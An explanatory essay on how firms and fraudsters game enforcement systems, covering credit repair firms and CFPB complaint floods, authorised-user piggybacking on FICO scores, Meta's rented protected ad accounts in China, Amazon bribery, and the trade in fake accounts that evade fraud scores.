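### Lexington Law and the ban on advance fees

People can dispute errors in their credit reports for free, so a credit repair firm mostly sells its time and its familiarity with the process. The Credit Repair Organizations Act of 1996 forbids these firms from misleading clients about their services, advising clients to lie to a bureau or lender, or charging before they finish the promised work. They must also give clients a written contract, tell them that they can dispute errors on their own, and let them cancel within three business days.

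Regulators have mostly used such laws against false promises. Duque-Ribeiro reports in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that the FTC and 24 state agencies announced a crackdown on 33 credit repair firms in October 2008. The FTC alleged that the firms had falsely claimed they could remove negative information even when it was accurate.

The largest case concerned when firms could charge. Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, the two biggest credit repair brands, belonged to a group of related companies with combined revenue of about $388 million in 2022. The companies sold by telephone, so they also had to obey the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which requires a firm to wait at least six months after achieving the promised results, and then document them, before it can charge. In March 2023 a federal court found that the companies had charged illegal advance fees.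 They filed for bankruptcy, said they had closed about 80% of the business, and in August 2023 agreed to a $2.7 billion judgment and a ten-year ban on telemarketing credit repair, as the CFPB announced.

The court did not find that the companies had gamed anyone's score, so the case cannot show how many of their disputes were over accurate entries. The CFPB also accused them of luring customers with fake real estate and rent-to-own offers.

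The companies could not afford to repay their customers. The CFPB sent $1.8 billion to 4.3 million people, an average of about $420 each, from its fund of penalties paid by companies that break consumer protection law.

The six-month wait protects clients from paying for nothing. It also gives firms more reason to look for real errors, because they can charge only for results that last. An accurate entry that a bureau deleted because a lender missed a deadline may well be back within six months, whereas a corrected error should stay corrected. A firm that charges in advance earns the same whichever entries it disputes.

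### A flood of complaints

Many people whose disputes failed also turned to the CFPB, and so did credit repair firms. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of complaints of all kinds as about 352,400 in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Complaints about credit reporting rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025. The number of people is smaller, because someone with a single error can name all three bureaus and the lender in one submission, which counts as four complaints. Frank on Fraud's *CFPB Cracks Down On Credit Washing As Complaints Soar* (2026), a post on a fraud specialist's blog, puts the number of complaints in January 2026 at a record 520,000.

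The credit bureaus mostly blame third parties who file in bulk. Experian argues that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes firms that charge subscriptions and use bots and boilerplate to erase accurate records. In June 2026 the CFPB largely agreed, naming credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools among the causes.

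The pattern of complaints supports this to some extent. Georgians filed about 4,300 credit-reporting complaints per 100,000 residents in 2025, and Vermonters about 150. Georgians may have more debts in collection, but their reports are unlikely to contain 29 times as many errors. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* counted complaints that used copied templates and found that some areas of Texas, Florida and Georgia had more than ten times the average rate. Shared wording suggests a common source, but honest people copy letters too, and the CFPB publishes sample letters for disputing errors. AI tools that reword each complaint will also make copying harder to detect.

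The total alone is weak evidence of abuse. If the FTC's figures still hold, more than 40 million Americans have an error that a bureau would change if they disputed it. Errors can't have become 37 times as common in six years, so the growth must have other causes. Bulk filing is one, but honest people also had more reason to complain. ProPublica found that the share of complaints that won relief, such as a change to a report, rose roughly tenfold from 2020 under the Biden administration.

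Consumer groups say the bureaus use the flood as an excuse to leave real errors unfixed. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica the bureaus "want to do as little as possible". She said only lawsuits and regulators make them try, and the CFPB has largely stopped pressing them since the Trump administration took control of it in February 2025. The law firm Goodwin counted six cases on credit reporting, monitoring or repair that the CFPB dropped in 2025.

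People often complain about all three bureaus at once, which makes them useful to compare. The first row below comes from the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) and the others from ProPublica.

| | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of complaints in which the bureau confirmed an earlier dispute, 2024 to mid-2025 | About 37% | About 90% or more | About 30% |
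| Complaints resolved in the consumer's favour | Mostly kept pace with complaints in 2025 | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | Rate roughly halved by October 2025 |
| Legal pressure from the CFPB | Binding order from January 2025 | Lawsuit from January 2025, still active | Planned action never brought |

The rate of relief fell at the bureaus that were not under a binding order, but not at Equifax, which was. If bad complaints had caused the drop, the rate should have fallen at Equifax too, so pressure from the regulator seems to have mattered more than the quality of the complaints. The evidence is not conclusive, because Equifax's order did not specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB and the bureaus used different definitions of relief. TransUnion also says that it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel, whose results are not public.

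One anonymous Texan complained that a fraudulent account was still on their credit report. Equifax provided relief, but TransUnion and Experian did not.

The CFPB points out that the number of complaints ending in relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. Complaints roughly doubled over the same period, so that number can rise while the chance of relief falls. Neither the total nor the rate shows how many errors the bureaus fixed, because a bureau can raise both by deleting whatever items people ask it to delete, whether or not they are wrong. Checking a random sample of complaints against the original loan records would help settle the argument.

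Companies can also return complaints without a substantive answer. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 for suspected fraud and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. One bureau, which the CFPB does not name, accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns. The other two bureaus presumably received similar complaints, so this one is probably quicker to suspect fraud. The CFPB and a House subcommittee had previously found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led them to reject legitimate complaints.

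### New hurdles for everyone

In early 2026 the credit bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to warn people not to complain before disputing an entry with a bureau. It also wanted the agency to block bots and bulk filers, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*. About a week after receiving a letter from the association, the CFPB added three notices that people must click through. They took effect on 4 February, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026) notes that they also appear before complaints about mortgages and other products. By June the CFPB required anyone creating an online account to verify an email address and a mobile number. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025.

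The identity checks should stop some bots and make it harder to file in a stranger's name. But they do not show whether an entry is wrong, so a credit repair client with a mobile phone can pass them and paste in the firm's text. The checks also keep honest people without a mobile phone from opening an account.

The requirement to dispute first is also hard to enforce, as the table's first row shows. About 90% of consumers said they had already disputed the problem, and Experian's records agreed, but Equifax and TransUnion confirmed only about a third of these claims. Differences this large probably come from the bureaus' records, so an honest person could lose a complaint because a bureau has no record of the earlier dispute. Wu also argues, in a statement published by Americans for Financial Reform, that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to go to the credit bureaus first.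 The Fair Credit Reporting Act does use an earlier dispute to decide which forwarded complaints a bureau must review, which gives the CFPB some basis for asking about one, but the Act doesn't require people to dispute before complaining.

Bulk filers in credit repair have harmed honest people who never hired them, as did the promoters who sent the IRS more claims than it could check.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

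Other firms add good entries to a client's record. A cardholder can let someone else use the account without making them liable for the debt. Lenders call that person an authorised user. Parents often do this for their children, and spouses for each other. The account's whole history then appears on the authorised user's credit report, even if they have only just joined.

Credit scores count authorised-user accounts because of a law against discrimination. In the 1970s many married women could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts in the husband's name only. Federal rules therefore require lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user and to consider that history when the spouse applies for a loan. Lenders do not tell the bureaus which authorised users are spouses, so a scoring formula can count spouses' accounts only by counting those of all authorised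 users.

In 2007 firms began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. The client paid a fee, part of which went to the cardholder, and usually received neither a card nor the account number. The client's credit record improved but their ability to repay did not, which makes this a clear case of gaming.

Avery and colleagues estimated how much a client could gain. They added one account, with 16 years of perfect payments and a $15,000 limit, to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on the 100-point scale. People whose oldest account was less than two years old started at an average of 37.9 and gained 22.4 points. More than a quarter of borrowers in the riskiest category, subprime, moved into the next one up. Among subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments, only 7.9% did.

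The simulation gives an upper limit, since few clients could rent an account that good, and it cannot show how many people tried. But it does show that piggybacking helps most where lenders have the least other evidence, because one long history outweighs a short record. The result is also consistent with FICO's evidence in an FTC case against RCA Credit Services, which had promised to raise clients' scores into the 700s. FICO's simulations showed that rented accounts rarely did this for people with low scores, and the court ruled against RCA. FICO benefits if its score looks hard to game, so the similar result from the Federal Reserve's economists is reassuring.

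### Who paid for the fix

Lenders complained to FICO, then called Fair Isaac, which announced in June 2007 that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. This would have made rented histories worthless, but it would also have removed information that helped predict repayment. Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts and found that it predicted repayment very slightly worse. Their data came from before the trade began, so the result shows the predictive value of mostly genuine accounts.

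Removing the accounts lowered authorised users' scores by an average of only 0.3 points, and married women's by less than one point. The risk fell mainly on people with little credit of their own. Those with no more than two other accounts, about 4% of authorised users in the sample, lost an average of 5.2 points. These figures understate the harm because the study left out people who had no account of their own. A widow whose only cards had been her husband's, for example, might have been left with no score.

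In 2008 FICO reversed its decision to exclude authorised users' accounts from its score. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that several banks had told the company they relied on its score to meet the rule on spouses' credit. FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* put the number of legitimate authorised users at more than 50 million. The company said it had found a way to count their accounts while "materially reducing" the effect of tampering, but did not explain how the formula would distinguish a spouse from a stranger who had paid to be added to an account.

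Secrecy is useful because a published test would show sellers what to imitate. But it also means that outsiders can't check whether the test misjudges genuine users with unusual arrangements, such as a nephew on his aunt's card.

### FICO's own advice business

FICO also sells advice on its own score, which gives it a reason to keep its formula obscure, as Sax and Wang point out. They also object that selling this advice lets people buy an advantage, and that the company decides how much its customers learn. People who are turned down for a loan may have little money to spend on finding out why.

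Other pressures limit this incentive. FICO earns most of its scoring revenue from lenders and other businesses, which would stop trusting the score if FICO's paid advice helped bad borrowers look good. Most of the advice is to pay on time and owe less, which isn't gaming the score. Federal law also reduces the secrecy by requiring lenders who turn someone down because of a score to disclose the score and the main factors that hurt it.

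Sax and Wang's argument is stronger when applied to the details FICO still hides, such as how many points a particular late payment takes off a score. FICO can say that it hides these to prevent gaming, but it also sells a simulator that estimates them. A customer who runs enough scenarios can learn a good deal about the formula, which weakens that defence.

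## Agencies that rent out protected advertising accounts

In China, Meta paid commissions to advertising agencies and treated their accounts more leniently when its software flagged an advert. Smaller agencies then rented out some of those accounts, even to people who said openly that they wanted to run banned adverts.

Most of what outsiders know about this practice comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in late 2025. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". Outsiders cannot easily check that claim because Reuters chose the passages. But in his replies Stone disputed what the documents meant and did not call them false.

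### A ban at 95% and a surcharge below it

Advertisers compete for space on Facebook and Instagram in an automatic auction. According to Reuters, Meta's software estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud before the bidding, and Meta banned the advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. Likely scammers below the cut-off could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an auction. Meta introduced this surcharge in 2024 and called it a "penalty bid".

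The choice of cut-off depends on how an enforcer weighs wrongful bans against missed fraud. If the software's estimates are accurate, 100 advertisers who score exactly 95% include 95 fraudsters and five honest businesses. An enforcer that sets its cut-off there treats one wrongful ban as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. The documents describe some leniency towards advertisers whom Meta had already caught. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 without being blocked. By contrast, Meta suspended the Pilates instructor Rochelle Marinato over one video of her dogs. The suspected offence there was child exploitation, which may justify less patience, but Meta did not weigh false positives the same way everywhere.

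Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. But a surcharge first drives out the advertisers with the thinnest margins, who may not be the fraudsters. Suppose a thousand views cost $10 and earn an honest shop $12 and an investment scam $30. If Meta suspects both and charges them $15 each, the shop stops advertising, while the scam continues and pays Meta 50% more.

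Meta's tests suggest that the surcharge discouraged some scams, but user reports are an imperfect measure because people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters messaging users.

Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026. Its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) argues that Meta did not need a surcharge because it could have rejected adverts it had already identified as likely scams. The argument is strong for an advertiser rated 90% likely to be fraudulent, but much weaker at 55%, where rejection would hit almost as many honest businesses as fraudulent ones and a higher price might be a fair compromise.

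In 2024 Meta found that more than half of Beijing Tengze Technology's adverts broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. Beijing Tengze was then one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers in the world. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. The company has since shut down, and Reuters found that the listed address of its headquarters did not exist.

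### How protection became a product

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies use them to advertise to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these companies in 2024, about 11% of its revenue. It sells most of this advertising through 11 large agencies known as top-tier resellers, which find advertisers and run adverts for them on "agency accounts". Meta pays the agencies a commission of roughly 10%. The large agencies share their accounts with smaller, second-tier agencies, whose clients often have no direct contact with Meta or the large agencies.

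The accounts came with a safeguard that Meta called "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". Meta's software often removes a flagged advert from an ordinary account immediately, but a flagged advert on an agency account stayed up until a person had checked it. The check could take days if staff were busy, and sometimes it never happened.

Such a safeguard is a reasonable response to false positives. A human check before Meta's software acted would have helped the owner of the pet-sticker shop, who waited 155 days to get her advertising account back. But a delay before the check helps fraudsters more than honest businesses, whose adverts should pass whenever the check happens. A fraudulent advert will fail, so its owner gains only the time spent waiting. According to one Meta document, the wait was long enough for scammers to reach huge audiences and achieve what they wanted.

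Some agencies openly sold this protection. Yinolink, an official Meta partner, promised on its website an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents". Yinolink did not respond to Reuters, and the claim is advertising with no evidence behind it. If it were true, the protection would be valuable. An account with a 50% chance of suspension each month lasts two months on average. Cutting that risk by 80% would leave a 10% monthly chance, and the account would last ten months on average.

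Tax accountants and search consultants have to work out an enforcer's rule before they can sell advice about it. An agency that rented out a protected account needed only its place in Meta's partner system, because Meta itself had weakened the rule for that account.

Other firms in the same market did sell predictions of enforcement and ways to disguise adverts. Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned adverts. The consultants described "ad optimization specialists" who exploited weaknesses in Meta's enforcement, and technology firms whose tools made fraudulent adverts look harmless. Fake and stolen user accounts were also easy to get. One specialist told a consultant posing as a customer that it made little difference to them whether an advert broke the rules.

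Propellerfish concluded that Meta's policies encouraged corruption in this market. It also found that people looking to break the rules considered TikTok stricter than Meta, and that Google required thorough identity checks. Such impressions probably affect where fraudsters spend their money, though they don't measure how much fraud each platform carried.

### A reporter rents three accounts

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the two Reuters reporters, tried to rent protected advertising accounts. He set up a flimsy website for a cryptocurrency business and wrote adverts asking people if they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He approached Bluefocus in Vietnam and Green Orange in Hong Kong, both of which Meta's partner directory described as "trusted experts". He also approached Uproas, an Estonian firm that was not in the directory but marketed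 access to protected accounts online.

All three asked whether he planned to follow Meta's advertising rules. He gave his real name, told them he did not, and showed them his text. Each set up an account for him within hours, charging a slightly higher commission and a signup fee of $30 or less, which he paid in cryptocurrency. Two of the accounts carried the names of GatherOne and Cheetah Mobile, both leading Chinese partners of Meta.

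His adverts began running within 20 minutes. Over a week they reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Dozens replied, and he told them he was a reporter and the offer was too good to be true. Meta's software had suggested ten AI-made versions of his advert, one of which asked people whether they were tired of living paycheck to paycheck. He turned these down, partly because some made claims that Reuters would not allow.

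The test proves that a stranger could buy access cheaply from agencies that knew he meant to break the rules, but not how common such agencies are. He was looking for agencies that offered this service, so the three he picked were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three acceptances would be consistent with a market in which only 40% of agencies said yes.

It is also weak evidence of how well the protection works. In an earlier trial without an agency, Meta's systems shut down his flagged advert immediately. The later adverts went live so quickly that the software may not have flagged them, in which case the protection was not tested.

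Stone said that company policy forbids Chinese partners from working with agencies or advertisers outside China and that Meta would investigate. Bluefocus told Reuters that it does not run banned adverts. A day later, someone using its official WhatsApp account offered Horwitz $500 to help create fake American accounts.

### From 19% to 9% and back to 16%

Meta's staff calculated in 2024 that about 19% of its revenue from China, more than $3 billion a year, came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The rate among typical advertisers was probably higher, because the total revenue includes spending by Shein and Temu, two retail giants that the documents do not describe as a source of the problem. The two companies were spending a combined $17 million a day in mid-2024. If they spent at that rate all year and Meta counted it all as revenue from China,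 banned adverts made up more than a quarter of the rest of that revenue.

Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China, and in the second half of 2024 the banned share fell from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late that year, the team was then asked to pause its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and ended a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the banned share had risen back to about 16%.

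Stone told Reuters that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it to be shut down and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, reports Stone's claim that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. That figure covers all of Meta's users, so it is consistent with a rise in banned adverts from China. Stone also said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million adverts from its Chinese partners in 18 months.

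According to Lazarus, Meta detected and disabled more than 99% of the reseller accounts found to be breaking its fraud rules without waiting for a report. This rate excludes fraudulent accounts that nobody found, so it could stay at 99% while fraud doubled.

Lazarus puts the number of agencies that Meta let back in at 4,000 and the advertising they brought in at $240 million a year, about 0.15% of Meta's revenue. Half of that advertising broke Meta's rules. Stone said that Meta again stopped verifying new Chinese agencies in late 2024 because so many were misbehaving.

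In May 2025, as violations rose, Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking adverts in the previous month, an average of $35,000 each. At that rate, the average account could buy another $3,500 worth during a three-day wait for a human check. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection.

That last figure may not prove that protection attracts fraud. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through the large agencies, so protected accounts might hold 75% of all the spending there, honest and dishonest. Testing whether protection attracts fraud would require comparing the violation rates of protected and unprotected accounts, which the documents as reported do not include. The figure does show that the protection covered a great deal of fraud that Meta knew about.

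When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only the accounts that human reviewers had found to be running almost only banned adverts. These accounts made up $2.8 million of the $28 million. Even then, the team first wanted to check that the colleagues responsible for advertising growth had no objection. Meta told Reuters that the numbers in the document were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

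### Prediction or will?

Some fraud got past Meta because it is hard to identify. Propellerfish found that fraudsters used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. Anyone Meta banned could sign up again with a new name and birthdate. Meta's rules were also too narrow. When police in Singapore sent it 146 examples of scams, its staff decided that only 23% broke its policies. They decided that the others violated the spirit of the policies but not the letter, so even software that enforced the policies perfectly would have let those scams through.

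The reseller system made Meta's evidence worse in one respect, since two layers of agencies stood between Meta and the advertiser. But each agency account carried the name of the large agency behind it, so Meta could add up the violations for each large agency, much as the Italian tax agency could group returns by accountant. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that a platform can measure each partner's violation rate and drop the worst. In early 2025 Meta began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad adverts, but Reuters found that this had changed little. One likely reason is that an agency can recover a lost commission from its client. The three agencies that Horwitz approached all charged extra for banned adverts.

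Meta failed to stop this trade more because it was unwilling to act than because it couldn't identify offenders. Its software and staff had identified the 800 accounts and Beijing Tengze, and its China team had already cut the banned share by half. The percentages are Meta's own estimates, and scammers may have changed their efforts at the same time for other reasons. Still, worse prediction doesn't easily explain the rise after the team closed, since Meta had no reason to lose what it had learned.

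According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million in the first half of the year. The limit covered revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as from scams. At their May rate, the 800 Chinese accounts alone would have brought in $168 million from banned adverts in six months. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

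Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from the scam adverts it considered riskiest, so the $135 million limit was less than 4% of six months' revenue from them. But the team could have removed more than $135 million worth of adverts before reaching the limit, because when Meta removes an advert, the next-highest bidder takes the space and Meta loses only the difference between the two bids. How much more depends on how far the scammers outbid everyone else, and penalty bids would have widened that gap.

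Meta's targets also allowed its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to fall slowly. According to Reuters, Meta estimated that these brought in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, and executives wanted that share to be 7.3% at the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Meta could meet such targets partly by growing, as the Santa Clara complaint points out. Its total revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025, so a fall from 10.1% to 7.3% would cut the share by 28% but the revenue from these sources by only about 12%.

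Meta disputes the 10.1% estimate, which Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive". Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told an advertising conference in early 2026 that it included honest businesses whose adverts scammers had copied. According to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026), she said that real scams "might" have accounted for 3% to 4% of revenue. That would be $5 billion to $7 billion.

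Meta's reported limit on enforcement applied to lost revenue, whether the adverts it removed were scams or honest. A company worried mainly about wrongful removals would have limited the number of honest adverts it blocked. There is still a reasonable argument for Meta's caution, because every limit on enforcement also spares honest businesses. The Santa Clara complaint quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta had put avoiding wrongful removals ahead of safety, a priority that many people who have lost an account by mistake would welcome.

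### The bribes at Amazon

The weakness in Amazon's marketplace was also inside the enforcer, but there individual employees sold the exemption. In the case against the consultant Ephraim Rosenberg and five others, prosecutors said that bribes bought inside information and reinstatements for suspended sellers. By their figures, clients gained an advantage worth roughly $1,000 for every dollar paid. When a decision is worth that much more to a seller than to the employee who makes it, someone will probably try to bribe the employee.

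Neither Meta's agencies nor the people who paid bribes at Amazon had to outwit any software, but the bribes may have done more damage to Amazon's evidence about its enforcement than whitelisting did to Meta's. When Amazon reinstates a suspended seller, the suspension looks in its records like a corrected false positive. If Amazon used those records to judge how often its rules were wrong, every bribed reinstatement would have pushed it towards loosening rules that were working. Meta's whitelisting left no such false record, and its staff could see quite clearly which accounts were causing harm.

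The remedies differ too. The Amazon employees were cheating the company as well as honest sellers, so prosecutors could punish the people involved and Amazon had good reason to tighten access to its systems. Prosecuting a few Meta employees would have achieved little, because the protection was company policy and earned the company money. Changing that policy required Meta's leaders to change their minds or outsiders to impose higher financial costs on the company.

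### Meta and its regulators in 2026

Meta deleted its partner directory shortly before Reuters published its investigation of the Chinese agencies in December 2025. In February 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former partners that offered sham account-restoration services or rented out trusted accounts. It also sued scam advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam, and said it was reviewing its partner programme and improving how it vets applicants.

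It should not have been difficult to find more than eight. Meta had over 2,000 partners in December 2025, according to the County of Santa Clara, and some described this business in Meta's partner directory. The county quotes an entry from a firm called Digital Pyramid, which said it specialised in renting out advertising accounts and offered "whitelisted" ones. Another firm offered to reverse bans. To earn one of Meta's partner badges, a firm had to show at least $2 million of advertising spending over 180 days, which a successful supplier to fraudsters could do. These are allegations, and Quartz (2026) quotes Meta as replying, "We will fight this lawsuit."

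Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) sued in April under Washington, DC's consumer protection law. The US Virgin Islands also sued, and in September a judge was deciding whether the exchange of evidence should continue while Meta sought to have the case dismissed (Simon, 2026).

Investors who lost money to scams have had mixed results suing Meta in California's federal courts. Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. In March a judge ruled that it did not protect Meta at that stage of one case, because the investors had sufficiently alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The AI-written versions of Horwitz's advert are therefore legally important.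 But Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that in June a judge dismissed a proposed class action over AI-assisted investment scams, because federal securities law barred the investors' claims under state law. In a third case, brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

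American politicians and regulators have mostly asked questions so far. In February members of the House Stop Scams Caucus (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg, criticising Meta for requiring a high level of certainty before removing scam adverts. In September the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on whether to update its rules on impersonation scams. It complained that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*.

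The European Union could impose a much larger cost. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, accuses Meta of failing to assess the risk of scam adverts properly and of doing too little about it. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the adverts it shows, for example by verifying advertisers. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. In 2024 Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion and noted that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam adverts in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

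Taiwan ordered platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine them $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta complied after its staff worked out that the fines would exceed its profits there. In tests, Meta found that verification immediately cut scam adverts by as much as 29% in the places that required it, but its systems then showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries.

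Meta (2026) plans to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%. For years it had avoided verifying all advertisers, which it expected to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet". For example, it identifies the account holder, so someone who rents an account from a verified agency appears under the agency's name. Unless Meta also makes agencies identify the clients behind each advert, wider verification could make their accounts more valuable to rent.

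## Sellers of fake accounts and fake reviews

A fraudster who can't rent a trusted advertising account can buy ordinary accounts by the thousand. Suppliers also sell phone numbers for verifying the accounts, home internet connections to run them from, and five-star reviews for whatever the fraudster is selling. Websites try to stop fraudsters with fraud scores, which estimate how likely a new account, payment or review is to be fraudulent.

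### What goes into a fraud score

When someone signs up, a website records device details such as the browser. It looks up the network address, which shows roughly where the connection is and whether it belongs to a home, a mobile operator or a data centre. It also measures behaviour, such as how quickly someone fills in a form, and looks for links to other accounts, such as a device that a banned customer has used.

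A simple score combines these proxies by multiplying odds:

odds of fraud = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is the ratio between how common a feature is among fraudulent accounts and how common it is among honest ones. Suppose that 5% of new accounts are fraudulent, which makes the starting odds 1 to 19, and that the website blocks any account with at least a 90% chance of fraud. With invented ratios, the score of one fraudulent account might change like this:

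| What the website detects | Address × behaviour × links | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre address, form filled in within a second, device linked to a banned account | 6 × 15 × 10 | 98% |
| The same, but with a home address | 0.5 × 15 × 10 | 80% |
| Home address and a device with no bad links | 0.5 × 15 × 0.5 | 16% |

The home address alone brings this account below the cut-off. Real systems usually learn from data how to combine features, because features overlap and simple multiplication would count the same evidence more than once.

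Intermediaries sell improvements to most of these inputs. Residential proxy networks route a customer's traffic through other people's home connections. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, describes shops that openly sell accounts with a completed identity check, and others that offer high-trust agency accounts for Google ads, similar to those that Meta's partners rented out. Some services sell an advance estimate of how suspicious the customer's device and connection will look. A customer who fails this check can stop there, which leaves the website with no record of the attempt to learn from.

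The ratios change as this trade grows. If fraudsters buy home internet addresses until they use them as often as honest people do, the ratio for a home address rises from 0.5 to 1, and the website can no longer use it to distinguish the two groups. Honest people then lose the extra trust they used to get for connecting from home.

Changing a device or network address doesn't make anyone more honest, so the makers of fraud scores have a much better reason for secrecy than FICO does. But that secrecy hurts people like the owner of the pet-sticker shop, who learned only that her violation was "system detected".

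### An enforcer that buys from the sellers

An enforcer that trains its fraud score only on the accounts it has caught will learn little about the ones it misses. It can get around this by buying accounts from the sellers. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought Twitter accounts, with the company's permission, between June 2012 and April 2013. They placed 144 orders with 27 merchants, who filled 140 of them. After replacements for duplicates, the researchers had 121,027 different accounts. The median price was four cents an account, and the purchases cost a little over $5,000 in total, according to Krebs on Security (2013).

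The merchants understood Twitter's defences well. Twitter mostly waited for an account to send spam before suspending it, so merchants could stockpile inactive accounts, which they held for a median of 31 days before selling. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. The merchants also spread their registrations over IP addresses in 164 countries. They registered fewer than ten accounts from half of their addresses, compared with 26% of addresses for other spammers and 73% for legitimate users.

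Thomas and colleagues found that the software each merchant used to create accounts left patterns in the names and email addresses it generated and in how it completed the sign-up process. They built a detector from these patterns and ran it on every account registered with Twitter over the previous year. It flagged several million. Twitter did not let them publish the exact number, and they also withheld the full list of sign-up events that the detector used.

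One freelancer's accounts matched the patterns of accounts from nine other merchants, probably because some merchants resold the same stock or used the same software. During active months, 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam came from the 27 merchants.

Twitter then suspended the accounts, including many that the merchants had already sold. The researchers estimate that this disabled 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered. The estimate is probably too high, because it is the share of purchased accounts that the detector recognised, and the researchers had built the detector from those same accounts. In a stricter test, they trained the detector only on purchases made up to a certain date. Two purchases were enough to recognise nearly all the accounts of some merchants, but others changed their software around October and January, and the detector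 needed new purchases to keep up. The paper also mistakenly describes 73% of the flagged accounts as sold and 37% as unsold, which adds up to 110%.

False positives seem to have been very rare. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter judged that 93% of those appeals came from fraudulent accounts, which leaves fewer than 60 honest appeals per million suspensions. The true number of false positives could be higher, because honest people who had stopped using Twitter might never have noticed that they were suspended.

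### Back in business within two weeks

Immediately after the suspensions, the researchers placed 16 orders with the ten merchants they believed had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received. One merchant said that "All of the stock got suspended" and that the same had happened to every seller. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, of which Twitter had suspended only 54%.

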